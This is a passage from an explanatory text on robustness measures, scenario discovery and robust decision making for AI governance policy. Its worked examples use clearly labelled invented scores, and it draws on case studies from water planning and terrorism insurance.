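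Scenario planners answer that this is why they write several stories. A reader given only one detailed future may come to believe in it, and offering five incompatible ones at least warns against that. Experiments on scenario use can test whether the warning works. In the meantime, a team can reduce the danger by basing its decision on the conditions that make a strategy fail rather than on the plot. Triggered regulation fails in Open Frontier because harmful models are widely available and fall below the thresholds. Those two conditions could arise without the rest of the story, such as the market crash or the conflict in East Asia, and they are more probable than the story as a whole.

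## Robustness: what it means to do well across futures

A stress test gives a result for every strategy in every future, and a government then has to use those results to choose a strategy. Counting failures, as in the test against the five UK futures, ignores how bad each failure was. Robustness measures are more careful ways to compare strategies, and each reduces a strategy's results to a single figure.

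A strategy is robust if it performs acceptably, by a stated measure, across a wide range of futures. Analysts have to state the measure because they use more than ten, which often give different results. A minister who hears that a policy is "robust" learns little unless the analysts also say which futures they tested and what they counted as doing well.

### Optimal, resilient, flexible and "no-regret"

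An optimal strategy gives the best result for one forecast or one set of probabilities. Water planners often invest in reducing risk until a further reduction costs as much as it is worth. *Risk, Robustness and Water Resources Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) warns that a system built this way may not keep performing if the climate changes. A robust strategy usually gives up some performance in the expected future to avoid very bad results in others.

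Resilience concerns recovery. If a hospital's AI triage system fails, the hospital is resilient if staff are working at full speed on paper within an hour, and robust if the failure never slows them down. A decision can also be robust. A fact sheet for Dutch water managers, STOWA's *Robustness of fresh water*, separates system robustness from decision robustness because people often confuse each other by not stating their definition. The measures below apply to decisions.

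Flexibility, the ability to change course easily, is one way to make a strategy robust. Triggered regulation is an example, but a flexible strategy can still fail if the change comes too late. Sarma and colleagues use the terms a little differently: flexibility lets a government pursue new objectives, adaptiveness lets it respond to surprises, and robustness lets it withstand shocks.

A "no-regret" measure is an action worth taking in every future under consideration, such as hiring staff who can evaluate AI systems. The name is misleading because such a measure can still involve regret in the decision-theory sense of the gap between a strategy's result and that of the best available strategy in the same future. A government could benefit from its new evaluators in every future even though another use of the money would have done more good.

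### Five measures and one table

Let f(x, s) be the score of strategy x in future s, and let n be the number of futures. The five most common measures are:

- *Maximin.* Find each strategy's worst score, minₛ f(x, s), and choose the strategy whose worst score is highest.
- *Maximax.* Find each strategy's best score, maxₛ f(x, s), and choose the highest.
- *Equal-weight average.* Calculate (1/n) Σₛ f(x, s) and choose the highest.
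- *Minimax regret.* Calculate the regret in each future, r(x, s) = maxᵧ f(y, s) − f(x, s), where y ranges over all the available strategies. Choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest.
- *Threshold share.* Set a minimum acceptable score t, calculate (1/n) × (number of futures where f(x, s) ≥ t), and choose the highest.

The following scores, out of 100, are invented. They cover four futures for the country that is choosing between the three example strategies.

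| Future | Early licensing | Triggered regulation | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 40 | 75 | 85 |
| Steady progress | 65 | 80 | 50 |
| Fast progress with warnings | 70 | 65 | 20 |
| Fast progress without warnings | 60 | 20 | 5 |

Early licensing is weakest when progress is slow, and voluntary commitments are weakest when it is fast. Triggered regulation does badly only in the future where dangerous systems arrive before anyone notices that they have crossed a threshold.

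A strategy's regret in each row is the best score in that row minus the strategy's own score. The best scores are 85, 80, 70 and 60, so the regrets are 45, 15, 0 and 0 for early licensing; 10, 0, 5 and 40 for triggered regulation; and 0, 30, 50 and 55 for voluntary commitments.

| Measure | Early licensing | Triggered regulation | Voluntary commitments | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score (maximin) | 40 | 20 | 5 | Early licensing |
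| Best score (maximax) | 70 | 80 | 85 | Voluntary commitments |
| Equal-weight average | 58.75 | 60 | 40 | Triggered regulation |
| Largest regret (smaller is better) | 45 | 40 | 55 | Triggered regulation |
| Share of futures scoring at least 40 | 100% | 75% | 50% | Early licensing |
| Share of futures scoring at least 70 | 25% | 50% | 25% | Triggered regulation |

Each strategy is best by at least one measure, so people who agree on every score in the first table can still disagree about which strategy is robust.

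### How much each choice depends on the set-up

Maximin uses only each strategy's worst score. Triggered regulation would lose to early licensing even if it scored 100 in the other three futures, because its worst score would still be 20. Maximin is defensible when the worst outcome is a catastrophe, but it gives whoever writes the most extreme future great influence over the ranking. Maximax is equally one-sided because it uses only each strategy's best score. Few people would openly use it to govern a dangerous technology, but someone who defends voluntary commitments only by describing how well they work when AI is harmless is using it.

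In the 1950s, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in which the decision maker gives each option's worst score a weight w and its best score a weight 1 − w. With the invented scores, voluntary commitments have the highest weighted score if w is below 1/4, early licensing if w is above 1/3, and triggered regulation only in the narrow range between. A cabinet that used this rule to justify triggered regulation would have to defend a value of w in that range.

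The average also depends on how the planners divided up the futures, although it looks more neutral because it includes them all. Giving each future equal weight is a kind of probability judgement, made by whoever draws up the list. Suppose the planners split "fast progress without warnings" into two futures, one in which the harm is an accident and one in which it is an attack, and give both the same scores as before. The averages are now 59 for early licensing and 52 for triggered regulation, which reverses the choice even though nothing about the world has changed.

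Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that its result depends on which strategies are available. If the government rules out voluntary commitments, the best score in the slow future falls from 85 to 75, so early licensing's largest regret falls from 45 to 35. Triggered regulation's largest regret is still 40. Early licensing now wins because the government removed an option it was not going to choose. Someone who wanted a particular result could add or remove a weak option to get it.

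The ranking of strategies can also depend on how analysts express regret. Weber (2023) uses relative regret, which compares a result with the best possible one as a percentage. Early licensing always achieves at least 47 per cent of the best available score (40 out of 85), whereas triggered regulation can fall to 33 per cent (20 out of 60). Early licensing therefore ranks higher on relative regret, although triggered regulation ranks higher on ordinary regret. Percentages make sense only if a score of zero means something definite, such as no benefit, and a scale that officials invented for one exercise may not have such a zero.

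Threshold shares are easy to explain, but the ranking of strategies depends heavily on the threshold. Early licensing is ahead for thresholds from 21 to 40, it ties with triggered regulation from 41 to 60, and triggered regulation is ahead from 61 to 75. Above 80, voluntary commitments are the only strategy that passes in any future. An official who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can largely choose the winner, so it is better to set it beforehand. Threshold shares also ignore how badly a strategy fails. With a threshold of 40, a score of 39 counts the same as a score of 5. Robust decision making, the computer search for conditions in which a strategy fails, needs a similar cut-off to define failure.

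Some measures favour strategies that perform consistently. One version of regret, listed in *Adopting robust decision-making to forest management under climate change*, is the largest gap between a strategy's score in the best-estimate future and its score in any other. If steady progress is the best estimate, the gap is 25 for early licensing, 45 for voluntary commitments and 60 for triggered regulation. Triggered regulation ranks last partly because it does so well in the expected future. A strategy that scored 10 in every future would rank first, with a gap of zero. Such measures show how sensitive a plan is, but judging whether the plan is any good requires a second measure.

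### Info-gap: how wrong can the best guess be?

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory starts from a best guess about the future and tests how far reality can depart from it before a strategy becomes unacceptable. The analyst sets a minimum score t and considers all the futures within some distance α of the best guess. A strategy's robustness is then

the largest α for which f(x, s) ≥ t in every future s within distance α of the best guess.

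Info-gap needs no probabilities. It also suits many officials, who have a central expectation and want to know how much error their plan can tolerate.

In a simplified example, the four invented futures lie in a line from slow progress to fast progress without warnings, distance is counted in steps, and the minimum score is 60. The best guess is steady progress. Voluntary commitments fail even if that guess is right. Early licensing passes in steady progress but fails one step away, in the slow future, so its robustness is 0. Triggered regulation is the most robust strategy, with a robustness of 1, because it passes in steady progress and in the futures on either side but fails two steps away.

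If the best guess is fast progress without warnings, early licensing passes there and for the next two steps, so its robustness is 2. Triggered regulation fails at the best guess itself, so early licensing ranks higher. That ranking depends on the choice of best guess, because both strategies score at least 60 in three of the four futures and therefore tie on threshold share.

The main objection to info-gap is that it assesses robustness only around a single estimate. Sniedovich (2012) calls the method an incautious way to handle severe uncertainty, because it measures robustness by a "radius of stability", the distance from that estimate to the nearest failure. Nothing beyond that failure affects the result. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* adds that the method is mathematically a simple case of maximin, applied around the estimate, and that its local character makes it unable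 in principle to deal with severe uncertainty. For this reason, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) left info-gap out of *Robustness Metrics*, a comparison of ways to measure robustness. They also point out that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor. For AI, this would mean finding a common scale for the pace of progress and the behaviour of foreign governments, then treating the two as equally hard to guess.

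Supporters reply that, under some conditions, the strategy with the larger α also has the higher probability of success, even if nobody can calculate that probability. But checking whether those conditions hold requires some knowledge of the probabilities. Info-gap seems reasonable for a regulator who has a good estimate and moderate doubts about it, for example of the cost of a reporting rule. It is poorly suited to uncertainty about the date of transformative AI, because there is no agreed best guess.

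### What comparisons on planning problems have found

An invented table can show that measures may disagree but not how often they do in practice. McPhail and colleagues compared them on three planning problems that other researchers had already modelled:

- *Adelaide, Australia:* 72 plans for expanding the water supply, in 125 scenarios, judged by how reliably supply would meet demand.
- *Lake Como, Italy:* 19 policies for releasing water, in 28 climate scenarios, judged separately on flooding and irrigation.
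- *The Waas, a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine delta:* 11 sequences of flood-protection measures, in 3,000 scenarios, judged separately on damage and casualties.

For each pair of measures, the researchers calculated how often the two put a pair of plans in the same order. Two unrelated rankings without ties would agree about half of the time. These are the figures for four of the measures in the list above:

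| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Maximax and average | 88% | 53% | 77% | 96% | 82% |
| Maximax and minimax regret | 92% | 50% | 78% | 96% | 71% |
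| Maximin and maximax | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |

The average and minimax regret agree in nearly every case, as they do on the invented scores. How often the other pairs agree depends heavily on the problem. On the Waas, a planner could use almost any of the four to rank plans by damage. In Adelaide, maximin agrees with the others less than half of the time, mainly because many plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario. Maximin treats these plans as equal, however well they do in other scenarios. The same could happen with AI if the worst future is so bad that no national policy helps, in which case maximin would give a government no guidance.

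McPhail and colleagues explain these patterns by breaking every measure into three steps. The analyst first decides whether to keep the raw scores or convert them into regrets or into passes and fails. The analyst then chooses whether to count only the worst future, a few futures or all of them. The last step combines the remaining values into one number, for example by averaging. Measures that share these steps tend to give similar results, and the last step had the most influence in the three cases. Measures of the distribution's shape, such as how sharply peaked the scores are, gave results that differed most from the rest.

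Whether the measures agree also depends on the strategies. If one strategy beats another in every future, it can't rank lower by any of the five common measures. The measures can disagree when each strategy does better in some futures, which is the normal situation in AI policy.

The same two measures can agree on one objective and disagree on another. One measure adds up how far a plan falls below its own median result in the worse half of the scenarios. At Lake Como, it agreed with minimax regret on 97 per cent of pairs of plans for flooding but on 6 per cent for irrigation. Climate models consistently project less water in summer, but the timing differs between scenarios. This gives the irrigation results a long tail of bad outcomes, which affects the two measures differently. A government therefore has reason not to adopt one measure for all its AI decisions just because it worked well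 once.

The comparison's agreement figures leave out the threshold share. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) recommend this measure in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*. They studied the Research Triangle in North Carolina, where water utilities can restrict water use, buy water from each other and insure against drought losses. Different choices of method led to substantially different plans. These choices included the robustness measure, how the analysts generated plans, which futures they sampled and how they identified the important uncertainties.

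Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, list the utilities' requirements. Reliability had to be above 99 per cent, restrictions had to occur in fewer than 20 per cent of years, and worst-case costs had to stay below 5 per cent. Of the robustness measures they compared, only one, the share of futures in which a plan satisfies every requirement, led to a plan that met all three. This is not very surprising, since the requirements are part of that measure, but it shows that other respectable measures can lead to a plan that its users would find unacceptable.

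The example scores hide this problem because they combine safety and economic benefit into one number. A score of 65 could mean moderate safety and benefits, or excellent safety and a ruined industry. A government with firm requirements for both should score each one separately and count the futures in which a strategy meets both requirements.

Herman and colleagues also advise planners to search for strategies rather than rank a fixed list, because a list written in advance tends to favour what people already do. Suppose the government adds an emergency power to triggered regulation that lets it suspend an AI system before a threshold is crossed, and that this raises the score in the future without warnings from 20 to 45 but lowers each of the others by 5 points. The new scores, also invented, are 70, 75, 60 and 45. Compared with the original three strategies, the new one has the highest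 worst score (45), the highest average (62.5) and by far the smallest maximum regret (15). It also passes a threshold of 40 in every future. Redesigning the strategy has removed most of the disagreement between the measures. Whether a real emergency power would gain those 25 points depends on whether officials detect the danger and are willing to act.

### Choosing a measure

McPhail and colleagues suggest matching the measure to the decision. A threshold share is appropriate when a requirement must hold, such as a city not running out of water. Regret suits a planner who worries about wasted investment, because it shows how much a cheaper plan would have saved. The more severe and irreversible a failure would be, the more weight the bad futures should get.

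AI policy includes all of these situations. Preventing mass-casualty attacks resembles the water requirement, and an official could reasonably set a minimum level of safety and count the futures that meet it. Regret would better suit a subsidy for computing power, where the danger is paying for capacity that nobody uses. When one law affects both, it's sensible to report several measures and say where they conflict. Whether robustness is a better guide than expected value is a separate dispute.

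### "Robust" advice on AI: tested or asserted?

Reports on AI policy often call their recommendations robust. This can mean that someone scored a recommendation across many futures, or only that the authors could not think of a future in which it would be useless.

Sarma and colleagues divide policies into two groups. Investments that are "robust across scenarios" are worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different kind of technology. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capability trends, and forums for international coordination. Timeline-contingent policies make sense only if AI develops at a certain speed. For example, the case for strict near-term safety requirements depends on powerful AI being close, while the case for waiting to see how jobs change before helping workers depends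 on it being further off.

Under this division, two of the three example strategies, early licensing and voluntary commitments, are timeline-contingent, but they suit opposite timelines. The reporting duties in the third, triggered regulation, resemble the investments in the robust group because information about new systems is useful however fast AI advances, but its thresholds depend on detecting danger in time.

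Sarma and colleagues assert that the first group is robust, and they give the good reason that general skills and institutions remain useful when the technology changes. But they do not test the claim by scoring the policies in a set of futures, and they do not compare the policies with other uses of the money or state a threshold for acceptable performance. Their own caveats also limit the claim. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they describe may not be ready by then. An institution that takes six years to build would not help if human-level AI arrives in three. It would be more accurate to call such investments robust to late arrival, and to the kind of AI that arrives, than robust to any timeline.

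The review also advises that security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would do far more harm than building evaluation facilities too early. This is a regret argument, which compares the losses from two possible mistakes. The review acknowledges that such arguments can justify almost any precaution if the possible catastrophe is large enough. It also describes the harms of premature rules, such as burdens on start-ups and research that never happens, as real but hard to measure. A government could test the argument by estimating both losses, even roughly, for each precaution it is considering, and would probably find that it holds for hiring a team of evaluators but may not hold for requiring a licence.

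### Capability-based planning for AI crises

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) does attempt a test. It uses a method from defence and homeland security, in which planners work out what a government must be able to do across many crises instead of preparing for the most likely one. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that infected people could spread without having symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. A capability such as fast contact tracing is useful against more than one disease.

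The researchers define a capability as an action on a target, for example containing an AI system already in use. They list 65 of these and assess them against 28 scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar scenarios, they vary three yes-or-no features within each group, such as whether someone intends the harm.

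Raters then judge each capability in each scenario. They say whether it applies, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether any substitute exists. They also score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A decision rule turns the ratings into a ranking, by calculating the share of scenarios in which a capability passes:

| Rule | A capability passes in a scenario if |
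|---|---|
| No-regret | it applies, is at least moderately effective and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive only | it has the top effectiveness score and no severe side effects |
| Do no harm | it is at least moderately effective and has the mildest side effects |
| No substitute | it is at least moderately effective and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | it passes the "no substitute" rule, counting only existential scenarios |

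"No-regret" here refers to the share of scenarios in which a capability passes a threshold, so a capability can rank first without passing in every scenario. This measure is unrelated to minimax regret.

In the pilot, bringing government institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this held in a full study, a government could start on both before settling its attitude to risk. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, because coordination helps in many crises but rarely ends one. Under that rule, bringing institutions together passed in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed systems came first with 32 per cent.

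The researchers tested robustness only in a small pilot, in which they themselves rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, none more than twice. They say they consider the specific ranking tentative. Its stability across the five rules is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all five count the scenarios in which a capability meets a threshold, and four use the same threshold for effectiveness. McPhail and colleagues' work on water suggests that measures this similar should produce similar rankings. When the researchers raised the threshold, the order changed, just as the choice between early licensing and triggered regulation changes when its threshold moves from 40 to 70. A stronger check would add a different type of rule, such as one based on the largest regret for a given budget.

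The set of scenarios is also skewed. Every scenario fits at least two of the UK government's five futures for 2030, but most are closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn. The researchers acknowledge that, without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios determines how much each kind of future counts. They cite the United States, where 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. A high rank in the AI pilot is therefore stronger evidence of robustness across different kinds of severe crisis than across different speeds of progress.

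Another result complicates the advice to start at the top of the list. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so the response would fail if any one of those 12 were missing. A ranking that scores capabilities one at a time cannot show this. A government that built an excellent coordination centre but had no legal power to shut down a data centre might be little better off in such a crisis than one that had neither. For these scenarios, analysts should score the whole package of capabilities as a single strategy, at its total cost.

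## Robust decision making: finding the futures in which a strategy fails

Robust decision making is a method for finding out why a strategy fails and how to repair it, which planners can't learn from a robustness measure's ranking of strategies. Analysts run a proposed strategy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, under different assumptions each time, and search the results for conditions that the failures have in common. Planners then change the strategy to cope with those conditions, and the analysts run it again.

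### An argument about combat models

Robust decision making grew out of a dispute at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of combat. In April 1982 Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, and a British task force set sail for the South Atlantic. Each side's forces were known, and there was time for an analysis before they met. RAND staff who distrusted the simulations challenged their colleagues to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined because they thought the models were meant to provide "insight", not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

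Steven Bankes, later a co-author of the 2003 book that defined deep uncertainty, offered an answer in 1993. He separated two kinds of model. A consolidative model gathers the known facts into one package that can stand in for the real world once someone has validated it. An exploratory model works out what follows from many different sets of assumptions and does not favour any of them. Exploratory modelling therefore means running a model over many combinations of assumptions to see what follows from each, without predicting which is true. In 1982, analysts could have asked which British plans would fail if Argentine missiles worked better than expected. They could have answered that without knowing how good the missiles were. (Britain did lose a ship to an unexpectedly effective missile attack.)

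Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the method in their 2003 book. In 2006, with David Groves, they published a general version for generating both robust strategies and narrative scenarios. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis "backward", since it starts from a plan instead of a forecast. It has five steps:

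1. The people involved in the decision agree on what the analysis has to include, such as their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each strategy in many sampled futures and store the results.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which a strategy fails.
4. They show the decision makers what they would gain and lose by switching to another strategy.
5. The decision makers revise the strategy, and the analysts test it again.

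### Framing the decision

For the first step, analysts usually sort everything into four groups with the initials XLRM. X stands for the uncertainties outside the decision maker's control, L for the levers the decision maker can pull, R for the relationships that connect actions to results, and M for the measures of success. This is how the table might look for the three example strategies:

| | Early licensing | Triggered regulation | Voluntary commitments |
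|---|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | Speed of AI progress; how readily developers move abroad | Speed of AI progress; time between a threshold crossing and serious harm | Speed of AI progress; how intense competition becomes |
| L: levers | Who needs a licence; which tests they must pass | Where the thresholds lie; how fast the prepared rules take effect | Which promises to ask for; how strict liability law is |
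| R: relationships | How licences change developers' safeguards and pace | How officials detect a crossing; how developers respond to the rules | How competition and the fear of lawsuits affect spending on safety |
| M: measures | Severe harm; economic benefit | The same | The same |

The measures have to be the same for all three strategies so that the results are comparable. The model also has to vary every uncertainty in the table for every strategy. The cells in the X row show only which uncertainties are likely to matter most to each strategy.

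Each run of the model tests one strategy in one future, which is defined by a value for every uncertainty. Testing three strategies in 1,000 futures therefore takes 3,000 runs. As with written scenarios, trying every combination of values is rarely practical. A common alternative is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each uncertainty into as many equal slices as there are futures and draws one value from each slice. A sample of 1,000 futures then covers the full range of each uncertainty, although it contains only some of the possible combinations.

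The decision makers also say what counts as failure. They might use a fixed limit, such as a maximum level of harm, or a limit on regret.

### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery is the search for the conditions in which a strategy fails. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines its scenarios as sets of possible future states that highlight weaknesses in a proposed policy. Analysts test the strategy first, then write scenarios that describe where it failed. The UK government's planners, by contrast, wrote their five futures before anyone had a strategy to test in them.

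Analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It looks for a "box", a set of limits on some of the uncertainties, such as "warning shorter than nine months".

1. The algorithm starts with a box that contains every sampled future.
2. It tries cutting a thin slice, often about 5 per cent of the futures, from the top or the bottom of each uncertainty's range.
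3. It makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
4. It repeats this until the box is very small, and it records every box on the way.
5. The analyst picks one of the recorded boxes. If many failures lie outside it, the algorithm can set its futures aside and look for another box among the rest.

The method is "patient" because each cut removes little, so one poor early cut does limited damage. Some analysts instead use classification trees, which repeatedly split the futures in two.

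Two numbers help the analyst choose a box. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside it, and density is the share of futures inside it that are failures:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

density = failures in the box ÷ all futures in the box

Suppose triggered regulation fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. In this example "warning" is the time between the day officials detect that an AI system has crossed a threshold and the first serious harm. These are four of the boxes that PRIM might record, with invented numbers:

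| Limits that define the box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Short warning | 500 | 190 | 95% | 38% |
| Short warning, fast progress | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Short warning, fast progress, foreign developers that do not report | 90 | 84 | 42% | 93% |

Each further limit raises the density and lowers the coverage. With short warning alone, the box contains almost every failure, but the strategy succeeds in 310 of the 500 futures inside it, so the description is too loose to be much use. With all three limits, nearly every future in the box is a failure, but more than half of the failures are outside it. Most analysts would probably choose the box with two limits. It contains 150 of the 200 failures, and triggered regulation fails in only 6 per cent of the 820 futures outside it.

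A minister can use that result because it shows that the strategy is mainly vulnerable to fast progress combined with short warning, and that neither does nearly as much damage without the other. The density of 83 per cent is the share of sampled futures meeting those conditions in which the strategy fails. Because the analysts chose how to sample the futures, that figure isn't the probability that the strategy will fail if those conditions arrive, and 200 failures in 1,000 futures do not amount to a 20 per cent chance of failure.

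### Comparing and revising strategies

Probabilities can enter at the fourth step. Suppose early licensing fails in more futures than triggered regulation does, 300 against 200, but in different ones. These numbers are invented too:

| | Failures inside the box (180 futures) | Failures outside it (820 futures) |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered regulation | 150 (83%) | 50 (6%) |
| Early licensing | 30 (17%) | 270 (33%) |

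Let p be the chance that fast progress and short warning arrive together. If the sampled shares are roughly right, triggered regulation fails with probability 0.83p + 0.06(1 − p) and early licensing with probability 0.17p + 0.33(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 0.29. Ministers who think all the failures are equally bad should prefer licensing if they put p well above 0.29, and triggered regulation if they put it well below.

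The analysts can instead change the strategy, which is usually the purpose of the exercise. They have to think of the change themselves, then use a computer to look for futures in which the revised strategy fails. For example, they could add the emergency power to suspend AI systems, which improved triggered regulation's invented scores. If the revised strategy failed in 90 futures instead of 200, they would search those 90 for a new pattern. They might find that most involve a foreign developer that ignores the suspension order, and the government would then have to decide whether that weakness is worth fixing.

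Analysts can also use an evolutionary algorithm to search for strategies. In this many-objective version of the method, the algorithm generates combinations of levers, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats. It ends with a set of Pareto-optimal strategies, meaning that no other available strategy does better on one measure without doing worse on another. For AI, that set might run from strict rules with little harm and modest growth to light rules with more harm and more growth.

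### A water plan in California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan aimed to meet rising demand by using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change, and in 2007 RAND helped the agency reassess the plan.

Lempert and colleagues report that RAND built a computer model of the region's water and used it to simulate the plan to 2030 in 200 futures. Six uncertain factors varied across the futures, including the climate, the cost of imported water and whether the agency would meet its recycling targets. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

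The statistical search found that three of the six uncertainties explained the failures, and only in combination:

- Precipitation fell by 10 per cent or more.
- The share of it that soaked into the region's aquifers fell by 3 per cent or more.
- Climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

If one or two of these happened, the plan generally coped.

The analysts then compared fixed plans with adaptive ones, in which the agency would check the gap between projected supply and demand every five years and take further action if the gap exceeded a set size. Adding these checks to the same early investments cut failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. A package of every improvement considered would have removed almost all of them, but it was harder to carry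 out.

Most of the gain came from the five-yearly checks, and the extra recycling and storage removed only about five more failures. That is encouraging for strategies like triggered regulation, but the model assumes that the agency always acts when the gap gets too large. A real agency might put off the expense, and a real legislature might put off an unpopular AI rule for longer. Tests of triggered regulation should therefore include the chance that the government sees the warning and does nothing.

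### When politics is one of the uncertainties

Robust decision making has also worked on a question where the main uncertainty was political. That may make it a better guide to AI than the Inland Empire case, because water obeys known physical laws. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism. In 2002 Congress passed a law under which the government would compensate insurers that offered this cover for very large losses. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, members of Congress wanted to know whether it would save taxpayers money or cost them more.

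RAND analysts ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The result depended mostly on two of them. One was the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, about twice the losses of 2001. The other was the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay for. Nobody could predict this share, so the analysts tried values from 0 to 100 per cent.

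The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had both assumed compensation of 0 per cent and concluded that the law would be costly. Lempert and colleagues found that at almost any other level it would save taxpayers money. Congress renewed the law. The analysts could show that the official conclusion depended on an assumption many people found unrealistic without having to forecast how politicians would behave.

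In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) makes a broader case for using experts in this way. He starts from the rapid growth in human activity, and in its effects on the planet, over the past 75 years. He thinks some kind of transformation of society is now inevitable and that experts and decision makers are both sure to be surprised. Experts who offer predictions under these conditions can lose the public's trust and make decisions worse. He argues that they should bring several models, expect to learn, and work out robust solutions with the people affected. In a related essay, *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), he adds that society needs experts more than ever because unaided intuition will fail.

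The water case offers some support. The agency won agreement for its plan even from customers who doubted climate change, presumably because they did not have to accept a climate forecast first. But this comes from RAND's account of its own project. Disputes over AI may also be harder to settle this way, because some of the parties are companies with a lot of money at stake in the choice of policy.

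### AI governance: proposals but no completed study

RAND lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where it uses robust decision making. Nobody appears to have published a completed study that applies the method to an AI governance question, with a model, sampled futures, a search for failures and a revised strategy. Lempert and others at RAND used backcasting and historical case studies in a June 2024 workshop on AI governance, described in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025).

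*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making as an alternative to policies that assume developers will stay in control. A more detailed plan from 2023 would begin with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate actors, here governments, companies, civil society groups and users, each follow their own rules. Analysts would search the model for futures with especially bad results, use an evolutionary algorithm to find Pareto-optimal policies for each of them, and then test those policies again in tens of thousands of other futures. The plan sketches how this might work for fairness in AI systems and for existential risk, but it describes both sketches as preliminary and includes no working model for either.

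A 2026 proposal suggests that someone build an open-source model for think tanks to adapt, or found a consultancy to adapt it for them. It lists many uncertainties to include, such as those in a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. China might blockade or invade the island, the chip factories might or might not survive, and the United States might or might not have stockpiled chips beforehand. The proposal's author had seen no computational exploratory modelling in AI governance and was unsure whether think tanks would have time to use it.

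In *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, Jonas, Echo and colleagues announced a "sandbox" for simulating AI policy, which they described as still incubating.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a completed study, though it differs from robust decision making in an important way. It searched for combinations of policies against three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested the policies, for example that news publishers should disclose any use of AI in their stories. The 31 policies against political manipulation alone can be combined in 2³¹ ways, or just over two billion.

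The researchers used a genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary algorithm, to search these combinations. For each one it tried, a language model rewrote three short stories about the harm as if the policies were in force. A model that the researchers had aligned with ratings from the public then judged how severe and widespread the harm was before and after. The score for a set of policies was

F = αM − βC + γD,

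where M is the reduction in harm, C is the cost and D is how strongly members of the public supported the policies. The weights α, β and γ are for the user to choose. The researchers estimated the costs themselves, and their ratings agreed only moderately.

When all three weights were equal, the algorithm selected only a few cheap and popular policies, but when harm reduction had priority it selected many. A government could use this to see how its priorities shape its choice of policies. In XLRM terms, though, the study has billions of combinations of levers and only three futures for each harm, all set in the United States about five years ahead, so it can't show under what conditions a set of policies would fail. Another limitation is that M measures how much less harmful a rewritten story seems to readers, which may differ from how much harm the policies would prevent. Barnett and colleagues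 acknowledge this and present the method as a way to choose which policies deserve a proper evaluation.

Language models could also play the actors in a simulation. In a traditional agent-based model, each actor follows fixed rules, and the user varies the conditions with sliders and runs large batches, which suits exploratory modelling. Actors run by language models can argue, persuade and react to the wording of a law. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) warns that some of this exploration may be lost, because users can still vary the conditions and compare the results, but the design of these tools does not encourage them to. A user can easily mistake a transcript of simulated officials debating a law for a forecast of what real officials would say, and may then see no need to run the simulation many more times.

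### Is there a model worth running?

The most serious objection to using the method on AI is that nobody has a trustworthy model of AI and society. Hydrologists understand fairly well how rain refills an aquifer, but nobody understands nearly as well how a licence changes what an AI developer does, or how much catastrophic risk remains afterwards. Running a bad model a thousand times still gives bad answers, and people who would have questioned a written scenario may accept those answers because they are stated as precise percentages.

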